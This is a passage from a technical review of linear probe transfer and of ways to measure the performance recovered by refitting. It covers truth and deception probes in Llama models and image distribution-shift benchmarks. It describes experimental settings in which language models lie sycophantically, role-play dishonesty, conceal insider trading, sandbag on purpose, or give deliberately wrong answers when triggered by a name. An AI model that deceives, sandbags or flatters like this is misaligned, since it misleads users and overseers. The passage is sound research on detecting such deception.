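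Training on both datasets together finds that head. In an equal mixture, the second feature's opposite associations with the class cancel out, so it has the same distribution in both classes and the fitting procedure gives it no weight. Neither dataset alone gives a reason to ignore that feature. Poor transfer between two heads therefore shows only that at least one of them depends on something the datasets don't share.

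Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found this pattern in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitional ("a triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional (facts within a story) and ethical. They also built two datasets of lies and used three existing benchmarks of deceptive behaviour.

In the first, about sycophantic lying, the model answers a science question, then switches its answer after being told that an expert user prefers a different one. In the second, the model is prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues label the true ones as lies and call this expectation-inverted lying.

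| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any single domain | The same domain | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| Other domains | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | about 0.55 |
| All domains together | Each domain | close to the best single-domain probe |

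Probes for the five kinds of truth transfer well between those kinds, though Ying and colleagues chose the layer and type of probe partly for good transfer. Transfer fails on the two new kinds of lying. The AUROC of 0.28 is well below chance, which makes sense for a probe trained on true statements labelled as lies.

The last row shows that one linear head can handle everything. This is surprising because a linear head can respond to the instruction to be dishonest by adding a constant to the score, but it can't use the instruction to reverse the sign of another feature. So the activations must contain some direction that relates to the label in the same way in ordinary and expectation-inverted prompts. That direction might be closer to whether a statement is honest in context. It can't be literal truth, because the relation between literal truth and the label reverses between the two kinds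 of prompt.

Ying and colleagues also argue that the ordinary cosine is the wrong way to compare heads. In their data, the ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, including definitional and empirical truth, where transfer was almost perfect. The activations have 8,192 coordinates but vary mainly along fewer than 200 directions. A head's weights along the remaining directions hardly affect its scores, but they count fully in the cosine. The alternative is the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

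cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A is the head from the source domain, w_B is the head from the target domain, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the target data. The numerator is the covariance between the two heads' scores on the target data, and the two square roots are the standard deviations of those scores, so the expression is the Pearson correlation between the two heads' scores.

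The two cosines can differ greatly. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and let w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the heads appear nearly opposite. The Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. Nearly all the variation is in the first coordinate, which both heads weight equally, so they rank most examples similarly.

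Across pairs of domains, the Mahalanobis cosine predicted the transferred head's AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five data distributions, R² was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis cosine and between 0.012 and 0.553 for the ordinary cosine.

Much of the R² of 0.98 probably follows from the formula rather than from how networks represent truth. The in-domain heads are almost perfect, so any head whose scores correlate strongly with theirs must also rank the examples well. The formula also needs w_B, which requires labelled target data, and anyone with those labels could measure the transferred head's AUROC directly. The result still helps interpret the ordinary cosine, since it shows that two heads can have a low cosine mainly because of directions that hardly affect their scores.

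This weakens Azizian and colleagues' argument from cosines, but not their finding that the probes transfer badly. They also trained a probe on six tasks at a time and tested it on the seventh, and performance fell substantially for every task. A more complex classifier with 16 small neural networks did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks. They also used labelled examples from the seventh task to find the best weighted sum of the other six tasks' probes, but it did worse than a probe trained directly on the seventh.

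A probe trained on all seven tasks, however, did only slightly worse than the task-specific ones. This could be because the tasks share a feature, as in the two-feature example, or because each task has its own feature that hardly varies in the other tasks. In the second case, a head could add the separate features together, and each would work on its own dataset without adding noise on the others. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up the seven separately trained probes works about as well as training on everything at once, and took this as a sign that the directions are separate. But adding the probes can also work when the tasks share a feature. In the two-feature example, (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the shared direction.

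A head should work on a new domain if it uses a shared feature, but not if it uses a sum of separate features. The seven-task experiment supports the separate-features explanation, at least for the correctness of answers. Ying and colleagues trained their combined probe on every domain they tested, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right for truth and lies. They suggest that the general direction may be a combination of domain-specific ones.

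Their own view is that both general and domain-specific directions exist, hence the "spectrum" in the title. To look for both, they trained a head on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process with new heads. Each of the first five directions worked across domains; the first had accuracies from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on one of the deception benchmarks. After removing these directions and others shared by several domains, they trained heads on single domains. Most of those heads were accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others. A head trained on one domain can combine both kinds of direction, and its training data don't indicate which ones will transfer.

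### Choosing which directions a head may use

If a head fails because it mixes useful directions with misleading ones, leaving out the misleading ones should help. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this with deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The source data are 59 honest and 172 deceptive responses from role-playing scenarios in which the model has a chance to lie. In two of the three target datasets, the model plays a trader who has used insider information, and either reports on the trade or answers a direct question about it. In the third, Sandbagging, the prompt tells the model to deliberately do badly on some tasks.

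Yoo and Skapars split the source activations into principal components. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all those before it. They kept the first 100 components and looked for a small subset on which a head trained on the source data would transfer well.

The search starts with no components. At each step, it tests each remaining component by adding it to the current subset, training a head on the source data with that subset, and measuring the head's AUROC on labelled target examples. It keeps the component that raises AUROC most and stops when none raises it by more than 0.001. Yoo and Skapars scored the final heads on target examples that the search hadn't used. The search selected an average of 15 components for the insider-trading reports, 8 for the direct question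 and 14 for Sandbagging.

| What the head uses | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Source-trained, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Source-trained, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Source-trained, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target-trained, 100 source components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

With the right components, a head whose weights come only from the source data does almost as well as one trained on the target data. The direct question was an easier case, where the ordinary source-trained head already had an AUROC of 0.874.

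This is an upper bound on what choosing components can achieve. The method can't be used on unlabelled target data because it fits the weights on source data but uses target labels to choose the components. Anyone who had those labels could do slightly better by training a head on them directly. The experiment shows that the source data contained enough information to fit a good head for the target, if the directions to use were known.

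The obvious ways of choosing components didn't work. Choosing those with the most variance matched the search only on the easy dataset. Choosing those that a source-trained head weights most heavily performed about as well as using all the activations. Yoo and Skapars also ranked the components by the weights of a target-trained head, then fitted a new head on the source data. This worked for the insider-trading reports but did worse than chance on Sandbagging, probably because a component can separate the classes well in both datasets but with opposite signs, like the reversed cue in the two-feature example. A head fitted on the source data then gives that component a weight with the wrong sign for the target data.

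The chosen components also vary by target. When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on each full target dataset, the two insider-trading datasets had no components in common, although each shared some with Sandbagging. So the search doesn't identify a single set of "deception directions" that would work on every dataset.

The second row of the table shows the result of choosing components without target labels. A language model, GPT-5-mini, read the source examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the contrast, and rated how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received the highest rating in two separate runs. One of these separates denying or deflecting from giving details, which could apply to many kinds of lie. By the paper's calculation, keeping these 19 components closes 78% of the gap between the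 ordinary source-trained head and the label-guided search on the insider-trading reports, but only 25% on Sandbagging. The test used one network and one small source dataset, so it is hard to know which result is more typical.

### The layer a head reads

The available features also depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 of 32 onwards, the probes are almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But from layer 4 to layer 10, their AUROC on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is close to 0.

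The probe therefore ranks negated statements almost perfectly backwards, as a head that relied on the association between city and country would. At these layers, the network seems to have connected Paris with France but not yet accounted for the "not", at least in the activations the probe uses. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe classifies negated statements correctly.

Poulis and colleagues followed this change by measuring two directions that Bürger and colleagues (2024) had described. The general direction correlates with truth in both plain and negated statements, while the reversing direction correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounts for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounts for about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction accounts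 for more than the reversing one, whose share is shrinking.

The two-feature example reproduces this if the features differ in strength. Suppose the first feature is truth and the second is the match between city and country, whose relation to truth reverses under negation. At an early layer, let the class means be ±1 for truth and ±2 for the match. A head trained on plain statements then has weights proportional to (1, 2). On negated statements, the difference between its mean scores is 1 × 2 − 2 × 4 = −6 and the standard deviation is √5, which gives a d′ of −2.68 and an AUROC of 0.03. With equal strengths, AUROC is 0.5, as before. If the means are ±2 for truth and ±1 for the match, the weights become (2, 1), the difference is +6, and AUROC is 0.97. On plain statements, AUROC is at least 0.977 in all three cases, so nobody could choose the right layer from in-domain performance.

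The cosine between a head for plain statements and a head for negated ones changes in the same way, from −0.6 to 0 to 0.6. *The Geometry of Truth* reports a similar sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions that separate true from false for plain and negated statements are opposite in early layers, later perpendicular, and finally aligned. These directions can also depend on model size. For statements that one number is larger than another and statements that it is smaller, they are opposite in LLaMA-2-13B but the same in the 70B version.

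Moving to a later layer doesn't always solve the problem. In Wang and colleagues' malicious-prompt experiments, a Llama-3.1 (8B) probe caught 23.3% of AdvBench from the first layer, 31.7% from the middle and 41.7% from the last, all far below its in-domain accuracy. Similarly, truth probes on the middle layers handle negation but not every other kind of statement. Poulis and colleagues tested statements that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. With two cities, the network may be able to check each one separately without counting, so the two kinds of statement may involve different computations.

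The text around a statement can also change which head works. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the resulting probes had low cosine similarity with probes trained on the bare statements, especially in the early and middle layers. At some layers, a probe trained on bare city statements did much worse when the question was added, although the statements and their labels were the same. But adding the question also made some probes transfer better between tasks. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to statements about cities without the question, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 on them when the question was included.

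## How is the share of performance recovered by retraining measured?

The share of performance recovered by refitting is the gain from refitting divided by the loss in transfer. Calculating it takes three results: the original head's performance on source data, its performance on target data, and the refitted head's performance on target data. The share depends on what counts as full recovery and on the scale used to measure performance, so the same improvement can come out as 78% by one calculation and 60% by another.

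### Splitting the loss in two

Call the three results P_source, P_transferred and P_refitted. All three use the same frozen network, and each comes from examples outside the head's training set. The total drop is P_source − P_transferred. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, split this drop by adding and subtracting P_refitted:

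P_source − P_transferred = (P_refitted − P_transferred) + (P_source − P_refitted) = b + s

They call b the linear head bias. It is the part of the drop that a new head removes. The remainder, s, is the shift sensitivity. Shi and colleagues report b and s separately, and dividing b by their sum gives the recovered share:

recovered share = b / (b + s) = (P_refitted − P_transferred) / (P_source − P_transferred)

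One of their experiments uses images that join a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset to a photograph from CIFAR-10. In the source data, a 0 always comes with a car and a 1 with a plane. In the target data, the pairs are random. The head has to identify the photograph, but on the source data it could do so from the digit alone.

Shi and colleagues trained networks on the source images in several ways. A supervised network learns to predict the label. SimCLR uses no labels, and learns to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same image. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct the image from a compressed version. They then froze each network and fitted one head on source images and another on target images. These are the results for the photographs, in per cent, with the first two columns worked out from the other figures:

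| Network | Source head, source data | Source head, target data | Refitted head, target data | b | s | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 99.9 | 50.3 | 85.8 | 35.5 | 14.1 | 72% |
| Autoencoder | 99.9 | 50.9 | 81.1 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 62% |
| Supervised | 99.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 | 47.6 | 2% |

All three networks lose almost the same amount of accuracy in transfer, and their transferred heads end up near 50%, which is chance for two classes. The networks differ only after their heads are refitted. On the SimCLR network, a new head recovers 35.5/(35.5 + 14.1), or 72%, of the lost accuracy. On the supervised network, it recovers 0.8/(0.8 + 47.6), or 2%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the supervised representation lacks the features of the photographs, but this result can only show that the features aren't there in a form a linear head can use.

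### A high share can go with poor performance

The recovered share doesn't measure how good the network was to begin with. Shi and colleagues also used two datasets of real images. In Camelyon17, the head predicts whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the target patches come from a hospital that isn't in the source data. In FMoW, the head classifies what satellite images show, and the figures are accuracies for the region with the worst results. SimSiam is another method that trains without labels, and a variational autoencoder is an autoencoder that adds random noise to the compressed version of its input.

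| Dataset | Network | Source head, source data | Source head, target data | Refitted head, target data | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Variational autoencoder | 88.6 | 49.1 | 88.1 | 99% |
| Camelyon17 | SimCLR | 93.1 | 84.4 | 92.7 | 95% |
| FMoW | SimSiam | 32.4 | 21.5 | 27.8 | 58% |
| FMoW | Supervised | 73.3 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 15% |

On Camelyon17, the variational autoencoder has a higher recovered share than SimCLR because its transferred head was no better than guessing, which left a lot to recover. SimCLR is still more accurate both before and after refitting. On FMoW, the supervised network has by far the lower share but the better accuracy in every column. Its accuracy has more room to drop because it starts at 73.3% on the source data. Likewise, SimSiam's shift sensitivity is only 4.6 points largely because its source accuracy is just 32.4%. The recovered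 share is useful for diagnosing where a loss came from, but P_refitted is the better measure for choosing a network, or P_transferred if there will be no target labels.

Even as a diagnosis, b can combine the effects of two repairs when the measure is accuracy, because refitting changes both the threshold and the direction. In the earlier example where every score drops by two standard deviations, refitting raises accuracy from 58% back to 84%, a recovered share of 100%, although AUROC never fell. The two repairs can be separated with a fourth result, the source head's accuracy on target data after resetting only its threshold.

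There is also a trap in the vocabulary. Shi and colleagues call the total drop b + s "effective robustness", a term that Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had introduced for a different quantity:

ρ = P_transferred − β(P_source)

Here β(x) is the target accuracy expected of an ordinary model with source accuracy x. Taori and colleagues estimated it by fitting a line to the accuracies of 78 standard image classifiers. Suppose ordinary models with 80% source accuracy get 68% on the target data, and a new model with 80% source accuracy gets 70%. The new model's accuracy drops by 10 points, but its effective robustness is +2 points. An ordinary model has an effective robustness of zero, however large its drop.

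Shi and colleagues say in a footnote that they reversed the sign of the original definition, but they also replaced β(x) with x. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) keeps the original meaning and notes that training on a random subset of the data changes a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. Figures from the two definitions aren't comparable.

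### What counts as full recovery

The recovered share is a case of a more general ratio, which measures how far a new result has moved from a floor towards a ceiling:

(P_new − P_floor) / (P_ceiling − P_floor)

The share recovered is b/(b + s) when the transferred head is the floor and source performance is the ceiling. Source performance is a sensible ceiling if the two test sets are equally hard. Taori and colleagues tried to ensure this by using natural test sets whose labels people had carefully checked. They also cite evidence that humans do about equally well on the original ImageNet test set and ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce it.

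If the target data are harder to classify, refitting may be unable to restore source performance. In the two-feature example with an uninformative cue, AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.841 and refitting raised it to 0.921, recovering 59% of the loss by the formula. No classifier could exceed 0.921 on those target data, so refitting recovered as much as was possible. A shift sensitivity above zero therefore doesn't show that the network represents the target data badly.

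Using a head trained on target data as the ceiling avoids this problem, because the ceiling and the floor come from the same test. This ceiling can't measure the benefit of refitting, which would recover 100% by definition, but it is useful for judging methods that try to improve a head without target labels.

A third possible ceiling is a whole network trained on target data. This shows how much performance is still missing because the representation stays frozen. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark from which Camelyon17 and FMoW come, distinguishes three comparisons for whole networks:

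- Train-to-train: train on source data and test on other source data.
- Test-to-test: train on target data and test on other target data.
- Mixed-to-test: train on a mixture of source and target data and test on target data.

Train-to-train corresponds to P_source and has the same weakness, since one hospital's slides may be harder to read than another's. The other two comparisons use the same target test set as the transferred network, so a gap in performance reflects the training data. Mixed-to-test is useful when there are too few target examples to train a network on them alone. Rosenfeld and colleagues get a ceiling of this kind from a network trained with target samples throughout.

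The deception probes show how much the ceiling can matter. When Yoo and Skapars let a language model choose the components, AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on the insider-trading reports and from 0.606 to 0.662 on Sandbagging. This wasn't refitting, but the same ratio applies to any improvement. The first row of the table uses their own ceiling, and the other two ceilings give lower shares:

| Ceiling | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
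|---|---|---|
| Source-trained head, components chosen with target labels | 78% (ceiling 0.929) | 25% (ceiling 0.832) |
| Head trained on target data | 76% (ceiling 0.936) | 21% (ceiling 0.869) |
| Perfect ranking | 60% (ceiling 1.000) | 14% (ceiling 1.000) |

A perfect ranking is a poor ceiling because GPT-4o assigned the labels, and a perfect head would have to reproduce GPT-4o's mistakes. The head trained on target data isn't a firm upper limit either, because it used only 100 components and there were only 255 labelled insider-trading reports, 61 of them deceptive. With more data it might do better, and the shares in the second row would then fall.

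### Performance gap recovered in "quirky" language models

Another version of the ratio uses a different floor. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contains Bob. In the addition dataset, for instance, the mistake is to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as "25 + 13 = 48". They wanted to know whether a probe could find the correct answer in the activations even when the model was about to give the wrong one.

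They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them unchanged to Bob's hard ones, taking the easiest and hardest quarters of each dataset. They measured success by performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (AUROC − AUROC_floor) / (AUROC_ceiling − AUROC_floor)

Every AUROC here measures agreement with the correct answers. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts. That probe stands in for the model's own untruthful output. On hard questions, the ceiling averages 0.87 and the floor averages 0.53 across models and datasets.

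The best probe uses contrast pairs, so it takes the activations for each question twice, once with each possible answer appended. Its AUROC is 0.79 and its PGR is 0.75. Three other probes trained with labels have PGRs of 0.68 to 0.72, and Fisher's discriminant has a PGR of 0.60.

Mallen and colleagues also trained a probe on correct labels in Bob's contexts, which amounts to refitting. It has an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's contexts, for a PGR of 0.984. So a linear head can find the correct answer almost equally well in both contexts, and most of the information the transferred probes miss is still present in the activations. The comparison isn't exact, since the transferred probes use an earlier layer and the refitted probe uses the last layer.

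The PGR of 0.75 is for a transferred probe that was not refitted, so it does not measure what retraining recovers. The probe is three quarters of the way from Bob's answers to the performance available in Alice's contexts. If we use this probe as the floor instead, refitting closes (0.862 − 0.79)/(0.867 − 0.79), or about 94%, of the remaining gap. The same refitted probe, with the same AUROC, has a share of 98% when Bob's answers are the floor.

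### When the floor and the ceiling nearly coincide

PGR becomes unstable when its denominator, the gap between the floor and the ceiling, is close to zero. In Mallen and colleagues' capitals dataset, the questions ask whether a city is the capital of its region, and Bob answers according to whether it is the region's largest city. The floor is 0.89 and the ceiling is 0.93. The plain logistic regression probe has a PGR of −0.93 there, although its AUROC of about 0.85 is only about 0.04 below the floor. In the authors dataset, the floor and the ceiling both round to 0.64, and PGRs range from −23.80 to 5.38. Mallen and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble learning Bob's mistakes on these two datasets, which left hardly any gap to recover.

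A couple of such values can ruin an average. Mallen and colleagues therefore average the AUROCs, floors and ceilings first and calculate a single ratio at the end. The order matters a great deal:

| Probe | Ratio of averages | Average of 11 ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Difference of means | 0.69 | 0.88 |

Averaging the ratios would make the difference of means look much better, mostly because its ratio on the authors dataset is a meaningless 5.38. Averaging before taking the ratio also has a drawback, because it gives more weight to datasets with large gaps. The plain AUROCs for each dataset are worth giving alongside the combined figure.

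Shi and colleagues' digit experiment has the same problem when the head has to identify the digit instead of the photograph. All the heads are at least 97% accurate on the target data, whether refitted or not, and neither network loses enough accuracy for the recovered share to be meaningful. For the variational autoencoder, b is 0.5 and s is −0.1, giving a recovered share of 125%. For the supervised network, b is −0.3 and s is 1.4, giving −27%.

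A share slightly above 100% can also appear when the loss is large. On Camelyon17, the plain autoencoder has b = 12.7 and s = −0.6, for a share of 105%. Its refitted head did 0.6 points better on the new hospital than the original head did on the old ones. The new hospital's patches may be easier to classify, but the difference is also well within the variation between training runs. The loss is large enough here to conclude that refitting recovered essentially all of it.

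### The scale changes the answer

Some papers compare the transferred head directly with an in-domain head and report the share of performance kept. Suppose the transferred head has an AUROC of 0.897 and the in-domain head 0.930, as in one of Tsatsos's comparisons. There are at least three ways to express this:

| Scale | Calculation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Raw AUROC | 0.897 / 0.930 | 96% |
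| AUROC above chance | 0.397 / 0.430 | 92% |
| Class separation, d′ | 1.79 / 2.09 | 86% |

The raw ratio is misleading because a head that assigned scores at random would have an AUROC of 0.5 and so appear to keep 54% of the performance (0.5/0.930). Subtracting 0.5 from both AUROCs before dividing fixes this. The d′ scale also corrects for the way AUROC is compressed near the top, so the step from 0.897 to 0.930 counts for more.

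We can also compare the heads' error rates. The transferred head misorders 10.3% of pairs of positive and negative examples, and the in-domain head misorders 7.0%. The transferred head therefore makes nearly one and a half times as many mistakes, which is hard to guess from "96%".

Subtracting chance from the scores does not change the recovered share, because the share is a ratio of differences and any constant cancels out. Changing the units does not change it either, but converting to a non-linear scale such as d′ does. With Yoo and Skapars's own ceiling, converting the AUROCs to d′ lowers the share from 78% to 69% on the insider-trading reports and from 25% to 21% on Sandbagging. Near a high ceiling, the same gain in AUROC corresponds to a larger gain in d′, so a method that stops short of the ceiling recovers a smaller share when measured in d′.

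Accuracy raises the same issue. Taori and colleagues fitted their line on a logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. No scale is correct for every purpose. AUROC is easier to interpret as a probability, while d′ is better for comparing drops in performance at different levels, if the scores roughly follow bell curves with equal spread. Comparing a share on one scale with a share on another isn't defensible.

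### An in-domain head is not always a ceiling

A probe trained on the target data doesn't always beat one trained elsewhere. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that probes transferred to MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, generally had higher AUROCs than probes trained on MMLU itself. They trained the transferred probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for simple factual statements about animals, cities, inventors and similar subjects. To test them, they paired each MMLU question with its correct answer and with an incorrect one. They trained the in-domain probes on 70% of the MMLU data and tested them on the remaining 30%.

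One possible reason is a shortage of data. Bao and colleagues took 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, giving 5,700 question-answer pairs. Seventy per cent of that is 3,990, fewer than the 4,096 weights in a linear head on this network, so an in-domain head could fit its training set closely by relying on chance patterns in the sample.

The labels may also be harder to learn from. If the network can't answer an exam question, its activations may contain nothing that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one, and training on such pairs mostly adds noise. This should be less of a problem with simple facts about cities and animals.

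The choice of layer may also have affected the results. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 because true and false factual statements were furthest apart there, relative to the variation within each class. This choice favours the probes trained on factual statements, and another layer might suit the exam questions better.

Braun and colleagues' probe trained on olympiad problems, which slightly beat the in-domain probe on MMLU-Pro, is a smaller reversal of the same kind.

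If the in-domain ceiling lies below the floor, the denominator is negative, and a method that improves on the transferred head gets a negative share. It is then sensible to look for a better ceiling by collecting more target labels, training on source and target data together, or choosing the layer and the penalty again for the target. Those choices need separate validation examples, because picking the head that does best on the test set would make the ceiling too high.

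### What to report with a recovered share

Papers should always report the three underlying results with the share, so that readers can calculate b and s, try another scale, and check whether the gap was large enough to divide by. They should also describe the ceiling, because "78% of the gap" means little without that description.

The refitted head must also be tested on examples it wasn't fitted on. Shi and colleagues split the Camelyon17 and FMoW target data into ten parts, fitted the head on one part, tested it on the other nine, and rotated through all ten. Random splitting isn't always enough. If a dataset contains several paraphrases of a prompt, for example, they should all go into the same part. Otherwise the refitted head can do well because it was fitted on paraphrases of the test prompts, an advantage the transferred head doesn't have, and b comes out too large.

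It also helps to report the number of target labels. A head refitted on 50 examples and one refitted on 50,000 can give very different shares on the same network, so a low share may only reflect a small training set. In one of Shi and colleagues' modified versions of Camelyon17, the head refitted on a network trained without labels (BYOL) did 2.2 points worse than the transferred head. Results at several training sizes would show whether the share has levelled off. The number of positive examples is also useful, because it is often the real constraint. Only 61 of the insider-trading reports are deceptive, so each of the five test folds has about 12.

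The choice of layer can raise the score of either the transferred head or the refitted head. Mallen and colleagues chose a layer using only source data, taking the earliest one at which a probe's in-domain AUROC, minus 0.5, reaches 95% of the best layer's value. Tsatsos likewise used only the training groups to choose layers. Yoo and Skapars used layer 15 because Ying and colleagues had found the best transfer between domains there, which probably raises the transferred head's score and narrows the gap. For a clean estimate of b, the source head and the refitted head should use the same layer. If the refitted head uses a different layer, the estimate combines the benefits of new weights and a new layer.

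Finally, the share needs a margin of error, which can be much wider than the margins on the AUROCs used to calculate it. Suppose the transferred head scores 0.80, the refitted head 0.84 and the ceiling 0.85, so the share is 80%. If the true ceiling is 0.87, the share is 57%. If it is 0.83, the share is 133%. If the transferred head instead scores 0.60 and the refitted head 0.80, raising the ceiling from 0.83 to 0.87 only changes the share from 87% to 74%.

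The bootstrap gives a reasonable interval. About a thousand times, it samples the original test examples with replacement to make a new test set, scores all the heads on it, and calculates the ratio. Using the same draw for every head tested on the target data matters because an unusually hard sample tends to lower all their scores together. The interval reflects variation from the choice of test examples but not from training. In the Camelyon17 version with the strongest artificial link between hospital and label, the supervised network's b averaged 5.9 points, with a standard deviation of 8 across runs.

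Tsatsos averaged over eight test folds instead. For the comparison with AUROCs of 0.897 and 0.930, the average share of d′ kept was 0.88, slightly above the 0.86 calculated from the average AUROCs. The nominal 95% interval was ±0.19, or from a loss of about 30% to a small gain. Tsatsos points out that this interval is too narrow because any two folds share six of their seven training groups. If the interval for the gap includes zero, the ratio has no useful interval, and it is better to report b and s in points of accuracy or AUROC.

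## How much does retraining only the head recover?

Refitting the head on a frozen network often recovers most of the lost performance. In some image experiments it does as well as training the whole network for the target data, and in others it recovers very little. How much it recovers depends on what the network learned and on which examples are used to refit the head.

### Images from a new domain

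Rosenfeld and colleagues tested refitting on standard image collections that cover several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. The task is to recognise objects in one domain after training on the others. They compared refitting only the head on images from every domain, including the target, with training the whole network on the same domains. Both approaches started from ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

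Refitting the head raised accuracy by about 10 to 15 points over the best existing methods for unseen domains. The refitted head was usually almost as accurate as the fully trained network and sometimes more accurate, but on a few domains it fell about 5 points short. If those domains also gained 10 to 15 points, refitting closed between two thirds and three quarters of the gap between the best existing methods and the fully trained network.

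A linear head with enough features can fit almost anything, so the new head might have done well even if training on the source domains had taught the network nothing useful. To check this, Rosenfeld and colleagues refitted the head on the pretrained network as it was before training on the source domains, and it did not perform well. Training on the source domains had therefore produced features that also helped on a domain the network had never seen.

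Domain-Adjusted Regression trains a head without target labels. It rescales the activations from each source domain so that all the domains have the same covariance, then fits one head to the result. On Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, this head was about 3 points more accurate than an ordinary one on the same features. Gains on the other collections were mostly smaller, and accuracy on one domain fell by almost 4 points. Most of the benefit of refitting seems to require examples from the target domain.

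Rosenfeld and colleagues infer that a small amount of target data would be enough. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they trained the new head on 80% of the target domain's images.

### Birds on the wrong background

Refitting the head can also help when the source and target data contain the same kinds of image in different proportions. For the Waterbirds dataset, researchers pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. About 95% of the training images show a bird on the matching background. The two matching groups have 3,498 and 1,057 images, and the two mismatched groups have 184 and 56. A head can therefore classify most of the training images correctly from the background alone.

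Average accuracy hides the failure on these small groups, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, improved it with a method they call deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network on the ordinary, unbalanced training set.
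2. Discard its head and freeze everything else.
3. Take held-out images, which the network didn't train on, and keep an equal number from each group.
4. Fit a logistic regression head on their activations.

They repeat the last two steps ten times with different random subsets and average the weights. In the balanced data the background no longer predicts the label, so using it does little to improve the new head's predictions.

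The method was also tested on three other datasets. In CelebA, the head predicts whether a celebrity has blond hair, and blond men make up only 1% of the training data. In MultiNLI, it predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, and the surface cue is words such as "never". In CivilComments, it detects toxic comments, and the surface cue is any mention of a demographic group. The table compares the results with those of Group DRO, which trains the whole network while giving extra weight to the worst group. All figures are percentages.

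| Dataset | Original head, worst group | Refitted head, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Original head, average | Refitted head, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Refitting the head recovers 75% of the gap to Group DRO on MultiNLI and essentially all of it on the other three datasets. It also needs fewer group labels, since Group DRO requires them for the entire training set. However, refitting lowers average accuracy. Most Waterbirds images show birds against matching backgrounds, so a head that ignores the background loses a cue that usually helps.

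The original head evidently had access to good bird features too. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network with no mismatched images, and its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. They also found that the score for a whole image was roughly the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. The head in the two-feature example also adds its terms, so a misleading second term can cancel a correct first one.

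Retraining more of the network didn't help. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last block of layers from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy was 90.7%, compared with 93.1% when they retrained only the last layer. Retraining every layer from scratch gave 35.6%, because a few hundred images are too few to train a whole network.

The features can come from different stages of training:

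| Network training before refitting | Waterbirds, refitted head | CelebA, refitted head |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 92.9 | 88.3 |
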